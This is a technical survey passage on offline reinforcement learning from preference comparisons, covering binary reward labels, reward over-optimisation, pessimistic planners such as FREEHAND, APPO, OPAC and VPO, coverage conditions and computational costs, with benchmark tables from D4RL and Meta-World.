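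Kostrikov and colleagues showed its value on mazes where a simulated four-legged robot had few or no good complete routes to copy. Over six datasets, implicit Q-learning scored a total of 378, compared with 125 for a method that improves only once on the recorded behaviour. Conservative Q-learning, a 2020 algorithm by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, scored 304. Unlike implicit Q-learning, it evaluates unseen actions, but it adds a term to the loss that lowers their values. On walking and running tasks, the scores were close, with 692 for implicit Q-learning and 699 for conservative Q-learning. A million updates took 20 minutes with implicit Q-learning and 80 minutes with conservative Q-learning.

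### Binary reward labelling

The second stage needs only a reward for each transition, so a program could also assign rewards without fitting a reward model. Xu and colleagues assign +1 to every step of the preferred trajectory and −1 to every step of the rejected one. Any offline algorithm can then run on the labelled pairs.

This crude rule is optimal if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair occurs twice in the dataset. Each step's reward then affects only one comparison. The loss for that comparison falls as the preferred return rises and the rejected return drops, so the best fit assigns 1 to every preferred step and −1 to every rejected step. The same holds for any preference model, not just the logistic one, in which a larger difference in return makes the verdict more likely.

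Xu and colleagues also compare their labels with reward modelling in algorithms that learn a reward function as part of a model of the environment. When trajectories do not overlap, fitting a reward to the ±1 labels gives the same optimum as fitting one to the comparisons. When they do overlap, each pair still moves the reward function's parameters in the same direction under both methods, but by different amounts. In a logistic fit, a pair's influence shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the recorded preference. With binary labels and an absolute-error loss, its influence stays constant until its rewards reach their limits. The two problems are equivalent only if the preference loss is linear.

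When a state and action appear together in several trajectories, their reward is effectively the average of their labels. For example, a step that appears in three preferred trajectories and one rejected trajectory gets a reward of 0.5. This averaged reward is no longer the best fit. The labels also depend heavily on which trajectories are compared. The second-worst trajectory in the dataset gets +1 at every step if it is compared only with the worst.

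Xu and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. They used three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" recordings from the many policies produced during training, and "medium-expert" recordings from a partly trained policy and an expert. Scripted judges compared 20-step clips and made random mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model. On the D4RL scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The table gives averages over the three robots.

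| Recordings | True reward | Binary labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 79 | 54 | 53 |
| Medium-replay | 77 | 42 | 32 |
| Medium-expert | 99 | 100 | 84 |

Binary labels scored higher than the reward model on seven of the nine datasets, with a total score of 587, compared with 506 for the reward model and 765 for true rewards. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Binary labels also did at least as well in tests where the judge saw the same clip several times or compared the same pair ten times, although the optimality proof fails in these cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that the wider gap between the labels of preferred and rejected clips helps the second stage.

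The method's main limitation for the usual batch problem is that it can label only trajectories that someone has compared. In a million-step dataset, 100 pairs of 100-step segments would produce 20,000 labelled steps and leave the rest unused. A reward model can label the whole dataset, provided its predictions are accurate outside the compared pairs.

### How reward errors become policy errors

Those predictions are often wrong. Comparisons only loosely determine the rewards of individual steps, especially where data are thin. In *Efficient Two-Phase Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning from Preference Feedback*, Xu and Singh (2024) argue that this makes the second stage harder. In their experiments, the learner struggled to find good policies with the fitted reward, even though it could practise in the environment and lacked only the true reward. They got better results by first training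 a copy of the behaviour policy and then allowing only actions close to those the copy would take.

Optimising against a fitted reward until the policy exploits the model's mistakes is known as reward over-optimisation. Stitching makes it easier, since the algorithm can assemble a route that no recording contains and no judge has assessed. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example with six states and four recorded trajectories:

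- From state 1, one recording goes through state 3 to state 5, and another goes through state 4 to state 6.
- From state 2, both recordings go through state 4. One ends in state 5 and the other in state 6.

The best route from state 1 is 1–3–5. The step from 4 to 5 has a true reward of 2, but the model estimates 3. This makes 1–4–5 look better, so the algorithm takes that route.

The comparisons don't prevent this. The step from 4 to 5 occurs only in the trajectory 2–4–5, which was preferred in both of its comparisons. Raising that step's reward makes both verdicts more probable, so maximum likelihood fitting pushes the estimate up, possibly too far. Comparing 1–4–5 with 1–3–5 could correct the error, but the dataset doesn't contain 1–4–5. Implicit Q-learning doesn't protect against the bad route either, because both steps of that route are in the dataset.

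Fitted rewards can also vary too little. Yang and colleagues plotted fitted against true rewards for a simulated walker and found that the fitted ones clustered in the middle of the range. When rewards are nearly equal, the imitation weights are too, and the policy comes closer to copying good and bad recordings equally. Spreading the rewards over a wider range makes the weights differ more, but it also enlarges the errors in the rewards.

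### Anchoring the policy to recorded returns

Tu and colleagues address both problems with a method called DTR. Its policy is a Decision Transformer, a network that learns to imitate recorded actions given the recent states and the return still to come. After training, the user specifies a high return and the network produces the actions that went with high returns in the recordings. In the six-state example, a policy of this kind starting from state 1 chooses only between the two complete recordings that begin there, and it follows 1–3–5.

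Imitation of this kind is safe but stitches poorly. DTR therefore adds a Q-function, trained on the fitted rewards, and minimises

L_π = L_DT − λ × (sum of Q(s, â) over the sequence),

where â is the action the policy proposes. L_DT is the imitation loss, which measures errors in predicting the recorded actions and, as an aid to learning, the recorded states. The coefficient λ starts at zero and grows in proportion to the number of training steps, after scaling by the average size of Q. Early in training the policy stays close to what the recordings contain. Later it has more freedom to pick actions that Q favours.

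When the trained policy runs, DTR lowers the requested return by a fixed amount at each step because there are no true rewards to subtract. It uses five requested returns in parallel, ranging from half to twice the best estimated return in the dataset, and takes the proposed action with the highest Q-value.

Tu and colleagues deal with flat rewards by training several reward networks, normalising each one's outputs separately and then averaging the results. Normalising after averaging would also increase the contrast, but they found that it exaggerated the overestimates.

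DTR was tested on D4RL recordings with comparisons made by crowdworkers. The table shows average scores on nine locomotion datasets and six robotic-hand datasets. All four methods use fitted rewards.

| Second stage | Locomotion | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision Transformer alone | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Transformer with a Q-function (earlier design) | 78.3 | 41.1 |
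| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

In locomotion, the score fell to 79.6 with a constant λ and to 80.3 without reward normalisation. Normalisation lowered the score when Tu and colleagues supplied true rewards, so it helps only because the fitted rewards are poor.

The transformer probably makes training slower. Kostrikov and colleagues measured a training time of 960 minutes for the original Decision Transformer, 48 times as long as for implicit Q-learning. DTR uses different code, so this is only a rough guide to its training time.

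### Survival instinct

A policy can score well even when the reward it was trained on is poor, as Shin and colleagues showed in tests with zero and constant rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies, many of them with rewards that were zero everywhere, random or the negative of the true reward. On many datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards beat both the recorded behaviour and plain imitation, and some beat policies trained on the true reward.

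Li and colleagues explain this by combining two facts. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about anything outside the data, so they favour behaviour that stays within the recordings for a long time. The recordings usually stop when something goes wrong. In the hopper datasets, a recording ends when the robot falls. An algorithm that avoids the places where recordings end therefore keeps the robot upright, and since the recorded robots were hopping forwards, it hops forwards too. If the pessimism is strong enough, this happens even with a reward for standing still.

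The mechanism is visible in a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Trajectories that touched the lava ended early, while those that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic planner reached the key with all three wrong rewards, learning the same policy each time, whereas plain imitation failed.

The effect varies by algorithm and was clearest in methods with provable pessimism. Implicit Q-learning did well with wrong rewards on only some datasets, and conservative Q-learning failed with them on nearly all the walker datasets.

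Imitation causes a similar problem even without pessimism. The algorithm Shin and colleagues tested learns its policy by the same weighted imitation as implicit Q-learning, and when the reward is zero everywhere, it copies the recordings. The table shows returns in each task's own units, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
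|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Point robot in a medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On the medium half-cheetah data, copying the recordings already gives 95% of the return obtained with the true reward. In the maze, the recordings show a robot travelling to random places, so the right destination can be identified only from a reward.

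Given these findings, some of the D4RL results above are weaker evidence about preference learning than others. Nearly half of DTR's lead over implicit Q-learning in locomotion comes from a single dataset, the medium hopper recordings, where it scored 90.7 against 50.8. Li and colleagues found that the score in those recordings is almost proportional to how long the robot stays up, so DTR's gain there may come as much from keeping the robot upright as from handling reward errors. Binary labels matched the true reward on the medium-expert recordings but reached only about half its score on the medium-replay ones. The medium-replay recordings of the hopper and walker are the harder test because they come from many policies and have a weaker link between length and quality.

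Several datasets largely avoid the problem. Besides the maze and traffic tasks, researchers now often use Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as closing a box or pressing a button. The choice of recordings still matters. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards often worked on Meta-World too when the recordings came from a scripted expert with added noise, because successful attempts ended with a signal that failed ones lacked. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead kept the varied attempts that a learner made during training. They ran implicit Q-learning on eight tasks with the true reward and with an ordinary fitted reward:

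| Task | True reward | Fitted, 500 comparisons | Fitted, 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 93% | 10% | 17% |
| Pressing a button from above | 88% | 10% | 9% |
| Pulling a lever | 98% | 51% | 51% |
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 86% | 40% | 44% |

The recordings and the algorithm are the same in every column, so the drop from 86% to 44% comes from the reward. Doubling the number of comparisons recovered only a small part of that drop. The drawer task shows that a hard benchmark can still include easy tasks. Kang and Oh also used Meta-World to compare this pipeline with a more cautious planner.

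Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL's locomotion tasks for the same reason and used recordings from an exploration program that wasn't given a task. On four walker tasks, where a perfect return is about 1,000, three methods with fitted rewards averaged between 233 and 254. The fitted rewards may not be the only cause of these low returns, since the offline algorithm may also perform poorly on such recordings. Running the same algorithm with the true reward would separate the two causes. Li and colleagues also recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards and crediting a method only with its improvement over that baseline.

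## Planning cautiously where the data are thin

The two-stage pipeline plans with a single fitted reward. Some parts of the fit rest on hundreds of verdicts and others on one or two, but a planner that maximises the predicted return treats them all as equally reliable.

Suppose the robot arm can carry the can to the bin, drag it there or throw it. A judge preferred carrying to dragging in 80 of 100 comparisons. The same judge compared throwing with dragging only twice and preferred throwing both times. If we set the return of dragging to 0, the maximum likelihood return of carrying is log 4, or about 1.39. Throwing gets the highest return the designer allows, say 5, because the judge preferred it every time, so the planner throws the can. Yet a judge with no preference between throwing and dragging would pick throwing both times with probability 1/4.

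The more policies there are to choose from, the more likely one is to look best by mistake. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited coverage and the mismatch between the recorded behaviour and the target policy among the fundamental challenges of offline learning. The usual remedy is pessimism, which ranks policies by a low estimate of their value.

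### The best worst case

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, gets its low estimate from a confidence set of reward functions:

1. Fit a reward r̂ to the M comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within ζ of r̂'s. These functions form the confidence set.
3. For each policy π, find the function r in the set that minimises J(π; r) − J(ref; r), where J(π; r) is the policy's value under r and J(ref; r) is the average return of some reference behaviour.
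4. Return the policy for which this minimum is highest.

In one line, the rule is

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r in the set of [J(π; r) − J(ref; r)].

With dragging as the reference and ζ = 2, the return of carrying can fall from 1.39 to 0.91 before the log-likelihood drops by 2, while the return of throwing can fall from 5 to −0.55. FREEHAND therefore chooses carrying. With seven unanimous verdicts for throwing instead of two, it would choose throwing.

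A larger ζ makes the algorithm more cautious. In the theory, ζ is proportional to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable preference models, large enough that the set contains the true reward with high probability. When it does, a policy's worst-case advantage over the reference can't exceed its true advantage. FREEHAND's policy has a worst-case advantage at least as large as any target policy's, so its true advantage falls short of the target's by at most the gap between the target's true and worst-case advantages. Uncertainty about other policies doesn't affect this bound.

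When the dynamics are known, this argument leads to the bound

J(target) − J(π̂) ≤ c C_r κ √(log(𝒩/δ) / M),

where c is a fixed constant, 𝒩 counts the distinguishable preference models, δ is the allowed probability of failure and κ measures the flattening of the preference curve. The coefficient C_r expresses coverage as a ratio of two errors. The numerator is a reward function's error in the difference between the target's return and the reference's. The denominator is its typical error on pairs like those the judge compared. C_r is the largest such ratio in the class of reward functions.

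### Choosing the reference

The reference term cancels the overall level of the returns, which preference comparisons don't determine. Without this term, each policy's worst case would depend on the lowest rewards the designer allows.

FREEHAND protects only against doing worse than the reference, so the choice of reference can change the result. If throwing is the reference in the example above, its advantage over itself is 0 whatever the reward. Carrying could be worse than throwing by as much as 4.1, so FREEHAND throws the can.

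Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the recorded behaviour as the reference. Its average return under any reward function is easy to estimate from the recordings, and the learned policy should then do at least as well as the recorded behaviour, apart from sampling error.

### Three nested problems

Computing J(π; r) requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. When that model is unknown, Zhan and colleagues build another confidence set, which contains every transition model that fits the recorded next states nearly as well as the best one. The rule then chooses the policy with the best worst case over the rewards and transition models in the two sets. The error bound gains a second term, proportional to H and to the largest possible return.

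Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this planning step is computationally hard in general. If the reward is a neural network, no formula gives the least favourable member of the set. Finding it means minimising over the network's weights while keeping the likelihood above a threshold, which is a non-convex problem. The search over transition models is similar, and evaluating each candidate requires working out how the policy would behave under it. The least favourable reward and dynamics may change whenever the policy does, so both searches have to be run again each time.

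An imperfect inner search also makes the planner less cautious than the theory requires. If gradient descent stops at a reward function that is bad for the policy but not the worst, the search overestimates the policy's worst-case value.

Linear rewards remove the search over rewards. Zhu and colleagues keep the weights θ within an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂, so that ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ ρ. Let v be the policy's average feature total minus the reference's. The smallest value of θ · v in the ellipsoid is then

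θ̂ · v − ρ √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

The planner subtracts a penalty from the estimated value, and the penalty is large when v points in a direction that few comparisons covered. The penalized value is concave in v, and v depends linearly on how often the policy visits each state and action. Planning is therefore a convex programme when the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states and actions. The one-pass method of Li, Qian and colleagues also uses a pessimistic rule.

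For general reward functions, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint on the likelihood with a penalty:

max over π of min over r of [J(π; r) − J(ref; r) + β × (negative log-likelihood of the verdicts under r)].

A program can alternate gradient steps on the policy and the reward. This version needs a simulator or access to the environment, because computing the gradients requires fresh trajectories from the current policy.

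### APPO's game between policy and reward

Kang and Oh remove both the confidence set and the fresh trajectories in an algorithm called APPO, for Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization. They set up a game in which one optimisation chooses a policy and another responds with a reward function that makes the policy look bad. The response r minimises

J(π; r) − J(μ; r) + λ E(r),

where μ is the behaviour policy. The term E(r) penalises disagreement with the fitted reward r̂, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy π should have the largest advantage over μ after this response.

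The penalty is an average over pairs of trajectories A and B:

E(r) = average of | [r(A) − r(B)] − [r̂(A) − r̂(B)] |,

where r(A) is the return of A under r. It compares differences in return for the same reason that FREEHAND needs a reference. It also uses no verdicts, so the N unlabelled trajectories can supply the pairs. Kang and Oh considered using the loss of likelihood as the penalty, but that version has no statistical guarantee unless the game also includes the right Lagrange multiplier.

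Suppose 50% of the recordings show carrying, 49% dragging and 1% throwing, and let λ = 10. If a policy always throws, lowering the return of throwing by 1 lowers the policy's advantage over the recordings by 0.99. The penalty rises by only 0.2, because about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one throw. The minimisation therefore lowers the return of throwing as far as the reward class permits. If a policy always carries, lowering the return of carrying by 1 lowers the advantage by 0.5. The penalty rises by 5, because half of all pairs contain exactly one carry, so the minimisation leaves the fitted return unchanged.

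The general condition depends on trajectory coverage, C_tr, which is the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the recordings. If λ exceeds C_tr, changing the reward from r̂ cannot lower the target policy's advantage by more than it raises the penalty. The target policy then gets the same score in the game as it does under r̂, while policies that stray from the recordings may score much lower.

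### Replacing the reward with a Q-function

The game still contains J(π; r), which seems to require running π. Kang and Oh avoid this with a change of variable:

1. Let Q_h(s, a) be the total reward to expect under r after taking action a in state s at step h and following π from then on. Write Q_h(s, π) for its average over the actions that π would choose. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, gives

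   J(π; r) − J(μ; r) = sum over h of the average of [Q_h(s_h, π) − Q_h(s_h, a_h)],

   where the averages run over recorded states and actions. No trajectory from π appears on the right-hand side.

2. A Q-function also determines the reward that would produce it. At each step, that reward is r_Q(s, a) = Q_h(s, a) minus the average of Q_{h+1}(s′, π) over the next states s′. APPO estimates this average with a transition model fitted to the recordings.

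3. The algorithm can therefore search over Q-functions instead of rewards. For the current policy, it minimises

   sum over h of the average of [Q_h(s_h, π) − Q_h(s_h, a_h)] + λ E(r_Q).

4. It then updates the policy by multiplying the probability of each action by exp(η Q_h(s, a)) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two actions have probability 0.5 each and Q-values of 2 and 1, a step with η = 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38.

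5. After T rounds of steps 3 and 4, it returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The first part of the objective in step 3 lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. The penalty keeps the Q-values consistent with the fitted differences in return. The method uses only the best-fitting transition model instead of a confidence set.

### What APPO saves and what it costs

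Suppose the function classes contain the true reward, the true dynamics and every Q-function that can arise, and no return exceeds R. Leaving out logarithms, Kang and Oh prove that APPO finds an ε-optimal policy with

- M of order C_tr² κ² H / ε² labelled pairs,
- N of order R⁴ H⁵ / ε⁴ unlabelled trajectories, provided ε is small enough for this term to dominate,
- T of order R² H² / ε² rounds.

FREEHAND needs about as many labels as APPO, but the number of unlabelled trajectories it needs grows only as 1/ε². Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the number of labels both methods need, while the number of unlabelled trajectories grows by a factor of 16 for APPO and four for FREEHAND.

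The extra factor comes from the repeated updates. Each policy depends on the Q-functions of all earlier rounds, so the number of policies the algorithm might reach grows exponentially with T. The proof requires estimates that hold for all these policies at once, which makes N proportional to T/ε². Since T is itself proportional to 1/ε², N is proportional to 1/ε⁴.

The trade makes sense where recordings are easy to collect and labels are hard to get, but the bound depends heavily on the length of the task. If rewards can be as high as 1 per step, R can equal H, and the required N then grows as H⁹.

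Kang and Oh describe APPO as computationally efficient because each round solves two familiar optimisation problems, one for the Q-function and one for the policy. With neural networks, both problems are non-convex, and gradient descent may not find the minimum that the theorem assumes. The same is true of the initial fits of the reward and the transition model. APPO replaces an optimisation that nobody knows how to run with problems that people can try to solve using standard software, but APPO is not guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

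The tested version also differs from the analysed one. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, but a robot arm's commands are continuous. The program also drops the transition model and uses the recorded next state instead of an average over possible next states. When transitions are random, this adds noise inside the absolute value in E, where it doesn't average out. This is mostly not a problem for simulated arms that respond predictably.

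### APPO on robot-arm tasks

Kang and Oh tested APPO on the eight Meta-World tasks and recordings from Choi and colleagues. A script labelled 500 or 1,000 pairs of 25-step segments and marked a tie when the returns differed by 12.5 or less. The main baseline was the plain two-stage method, which trains a single-step reward network and then runs implicit Q-learning. APPO used the same reward model, so the comparison isolates the planner. The table gives success rates averaged over five random seeds. The true-reward column also uses implicit Q-learning.

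| Task | True reward | Two-stage, 500 | APPO, 500 | Two-stage, 1,000 | APPO, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button from above, with a wall | 56% | 0.3% | 64% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Pressing a button from above | 88% | 10% | 54% | 8% | 59% |
| Turning a dial | 75% | 61% | 81% | 69% | 81% |
| Closing a box | 93% | 29% | 18% | 27% | 34% |
| Sweeping | 98% | 87% | 27% | 88% | 17% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 86% | 49% | 54% | 51% | 56% |

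Across the 16 combinations of task and number of labels, APPO had the best average rank of the five methods, 2.125. The two-stage baseline came second, with a published average of 2.316, although the individual scores give 2.3125.

The methods differ little in rank but greatly on single tasks. In the wall task, implicit Q-learning succeeds with the true reward and almost never with the fitted one, so errors in the fitted reward must cause its failures. APPO succeeds with the same fitted reward, as a cautious planner should. In the sweeping task, the fitted reward is good enough for implicit Q-learning to reach 87%, so APPO's 27% must result from its planning. APPO may be too cautious there, or its optimisation may fail.

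The averages are weaker evidence. Choi and colleagues had reported 40% and 44% for the two-stage method on these recordings, but Kang and Oh got 49% and 51% when they ran it. Those differences are larger than the ones between the two methods in the table. APPO's results also vary between seeds. In the wall task with 500 labels, the standard deviation is 21 percentage points, and APPO's apparent win over the true reward is well within that variation.

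A separate test used recordings that included expert behaviour. With 500 labels, APPO turned the dial in 32% of attempts and the two-stage method did so in 16%. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 39% and 26%.

The main setting to tune is λ, which balances the two parts of the Q-function's objective. In theory, λ has to exceed C_tr, which a user can't observe. Kang and Oh used one fixed value for the main tests and found that APPO learned with a wide range of values, although tuning improved its performance and stability.

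### OPAC

APPO fits the reward once and then penalises departures from it. OPAC, the algorithm of Ren and Xie, keeps the judge's verdicts inside the loop and chooses a new reward function in every round. For the current policy π, it searches for a Q-function f and a reward r that together minimise

L(π, f) + β × (Bellman error of f under r) + β × (preference loss of r).

The first part of APPO's objective, L(π, f), sums the average differences f(s, π) − f(s, a). It makes the estimate pessimistic by lowering f for the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy on the comparisons. If each trajectory has a numerical score instead of being compared in pairs, OPAC uses the squared error between the predicted return and the score.

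The Bellman error connects f to r. It is the average squared difference between f(s, a) and r(s, a) + f(s′, π), minus the smallest average that any function in the class could achieve with the same targets. Without the subtraction, f would incur a loss whenever the next state was random, even if f were exactly right. Computing the subtracted term requires another optimisation inside the main one.

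OPAC updates the policy with the same exponential rule as APPO and also returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds. It needs neither a transition model nor a confidence set, but its theory requires the class of Q-functions to be rich enough to represent the result of one step of planning from any function in the class, under any candidate reward. With neural networks, each round is again a non-convex problem.

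With n trajectories, each carrying a noisy score for its return, and at least n rounds, Ren and Xie prove that OPAC's policy falls short of the best by at most about

H² √(C_sa / n).

C_sa measures coverage one step at a time. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often that action in that state appears in the recordings.

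Their lower bound matches this rate even when C_sa is at most 2, so poor coverage can't explain the extra factor of H that comes with having one score per trajectory.

The bound for comparisons has the same main term, multiplied by constants that describe how informative the verdicts are when returns range from 0 to H. These constants play a similar role to κ, so they may hide a much steeper dependence on H. The lower bound applies to numerical scores, and Ren and Xie don't prove a corresponding one for comparisons.

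The good rate also depends on the goal being a sum of rewards. If every step has to succeed, the number of trajectories needed is still exponential, even when each step is well covered. For example, a combination lock might have two settings for each of H digits. A behaviour policy that picks settings at random chooses each correct setting half the time, so C_sa is only 2. But only one trajectory in 2^H opens the lock, and all the others score 0. Ren and Xie also identify some objectives other than sums that can still be learned from a polynomial number of trajectories.

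### Covering steps or covering trajectories

OPAC's bound appears to contradict a result of Zhan and colleagues, who prove that step-by-step coverage isn't enough to learn from trajectory comparisons, even when the return is a sum of per-step rewards.

In a simple version of the example, the robot chooses left or right at each of the last two steps, and earlier steps earn nothing. One possible reward gives 1 for each left, and another gives 1 for each right. Half the recordings end left–right and the other half right–left. Each action appears at each step in half the recordings, so C_sa is 2. But every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 under both rewards, so each comparison is equally likely to favor either trajectory. The best policy earns 2 by choosing left twice under the first reward or right twice under the second, but the learner can't determine which reward is true, even with unlimited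 comparisons.

Ren and Xie assume that a single Markov policy made all the recordings, so each action depends only on the current state and step. Such a policy can't produce the recordings in this example. If it chooses left half the time at each of the last two steps, the choices are independent, so left–left and right–right each appear in a quarter of the recordings. Comparing those two trajectories reveals the true reward.

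Their proof uses this assumption through an inequality. For any error in the per-step rewards, let e be the average error in the total return under the target policy. Then

e² ≤ H C_sa × (average squared error in the total return on the recordings).

In the example from Zhan and colleagues, the right-hand side is zero when one reward is substituted for the other, because the two rewards give the same return on each recorded trajectory. The left-hand side is 4, so the inequality fails. One theorem therefore allows recordings that the other rules out, which means the two are compatible.

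The assumption often fails for real datasets. A policy that always ends left–right and another that always ends right–left are both Markov policies, but pooling their recordings reproduces the hard example. The Meta-World recordings are such a mixture because they come from many stages of a learner's training. A weaker form of OPAC's guarantee can still hold if one policy in the mixture covers the target step by step and contributed a reasonable share of the recordings.

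Without a condition on how the recordings arose, the safe assumption is trajectory coverage, which is much more demanding than state-action coverage. If the recorded action matches the target's half the time at each of 25 steps, C_sa is 2 and C_tr is 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Zhan and colleagues prove that some dependence on C_tr is unavoidable in the worst case. FREEHAND's coefficient C_r is at most √C_tr if the reference is the recorded behaviour, and can be much smaller when the reward class is simple. With linear rewards, the comparisons only have to cover the direction in which the target's average features differ from the reference's.

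The coverage requirement is also weaker when the judge compares two actions in the same state, a setting Zhan and colleagues study. The judge prefers the action that leads to the higher return if all later actions are optimal. The learner fits these preferences and picks the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state, with no worst-case planning. Step-by-step coverage of the best policy is enough, provided the recordings also include the alternative actions and near-ties between the best action and others are rare. If the best action is always better than the others by a clear margin, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But the judge's task is harder, because a recording of the next few seconds doesn't show what optimal behaviour would achieve from there.

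### Penalising rewards that promise too much

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid confidence sets by changing the reward fit itself. Their method, VPO, is mainly for language models that answer a prompt, the case H = 1. Among rewards that explain the verdicts about equally well, the offline version favours those under which the best achievable value is low. It minimises

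(negative log-likelihood of the verdicts under r) + α J*(r),

where J*(r) is the highest value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. That value includes a charge for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and multiplied by a coefficient β.

Adding a constant to the reward would change J* without changing the likelihood, so Cen and colleagues require the average reward under a fixed "calibration policy" to be zero. This policy serves the same purpose as FREEHAND's reference. For a single-step problem, VPO closely resembles the penalised form of FREEHAND, but it adds a KL penalty and does the two optimisations in the opposite order.

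In the can example, suppose dragging is the calibration policy, α = 4 and the KL term has very little weight. The plain fit estimates a return of 1.39 for carrying and 5 for throwing. With VPO's penalty, both estimates are about 1.18. The estimate for throwing falls much further because only two verdicts support it. The resulting policy carries the can 88% of the time and throws it 12%, so VPO relies less on the two verdicts without ruling out throwing.

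For language models, J*(r) doesn't require a separate search. The best policy for a given r has a known formula, in which the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model. Substituting this formula and using the calibration condition gives

J*(r) = −β × average of [log π_r(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)],

where the answers y come from the calibration policy and π_r is the best policy for r. The likelihood also depends on r only through π_r, so a program can minimise the whole objective over the policy's weights. In effect, the penalty rewards the policy for keeping the calibration policy's answers probable.

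Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for rewards that are linear in known features, and they report that language models improved at summarisation and question answering. The shortcut depends on the formula for the best policy. For a robot with unknown dynamics, computing J*(r) for a single candidate reward would require solving a complete offline reinforcement learning problem.

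## How the computation grows with the amount of data

Doubling the number of comparisons or recordings doubles some of the work in these methods and more than doubles other work. Some of the work doesn't change, because researchers choose the number of training steps in advance.

### One pass through each stage

When the reward is linear in d features, a program first sums the features along both trajectories of each of the M pairs. For trajectories of H steps, this takes about 2MHd additions and is done only once. Each gradient over all the comparisons then takes about 2Md multiplications, regardless of the trajectories' length. Li, Qian and colleagues used 4,096 features from a language model with eight billion parameters. With that many features and 30,000 pairs, one gradient takes about 250 million multiplications, which a graphics card can do in a small fraction of a second.

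This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network that keeps adjusting its own features. Computing each gradient means running the network forwards and backwards at all 2MH steps, so the length of the trajectories matters as much as the number of pairs. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives training times for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. With the same four-billion-parameter model, one pass took 12.4 hours on 36,299 pairs and 15.5 hours on 61,054 pairs from another dataset. The larger dataset had 68% more pairs but took only 25% more time, probably because the pairs in the smaller one are longer. The smaller dataset is *HelpSteer3-Preference* by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in which the conversation before the two answers averages 2,638 characters.

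The table lists the main costs for full trajectories. For short segments, the segment length replaces H in the rows about comparisons.

| Work | Amount | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up features, linear reward | 2MHd additions, once | Data |
| One gradient over all pairs, linear reward | About 2Md multiplications | Data |
| One gradient over all pairs, neural network | 2MH steps, forwards and backwards | Data |
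| Labelling the recordings with fitted rewards | NH steps, forwards only, once | Data |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Number of updates × minibatch size | Budget |
| Storing the recordings | NH transitions | Data |
| Storing the comparisons, linear reward | Md numbers | Data |

Memory is rarely a problem with data from simulated robots. A million transitions with 20 numbers each take up about 80 megabytes, and each comparison only needs to store two positions in the recordings. Feature vectors from a language model are larger, and take up about 490 megabytes for 30,000 pairs with 4,096 features each.

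The number of features matters more when a method uses second derivatives. Newton's method needs only a few updates, but each one takes on the order of Md² operations to build the Hessian and d³ to solve the equations. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) avoids repeated updates for linear rewards. Its method converts the share of comparisons that one action won against another into a difference in reward, so eight wins out of ten become log 4. It then combines these differences with a form of weighted least squares. The total is again of order Md² + d³. With 4,096 features, the first term alone is about as much work as 2,048 passes of gradient descent, so the method suits problems with few features. It also works best when judges compare the same two actions many times, because after a single comparison the share is 0 or 1 and the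 estimated difference is the largest the designer allows.

### What a training budget fixes

Implicit Q-learning usually runs for about a million updates. With minibatches of 256, it processes 256 million transitions, so its running time doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. It uses each transition about 256 times if the dataset has a million transitions, and about 26 times if it has ten million. The policy may need more updates to benefit from the larger dataset, but the algorithm does not require them.

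The theoretical guarantee for OPAC with scored trajectories requires at least as many rounds as there are trajectories. If every round goes through all the trajectories once, the total computation grows at least as fast as the square of their number.

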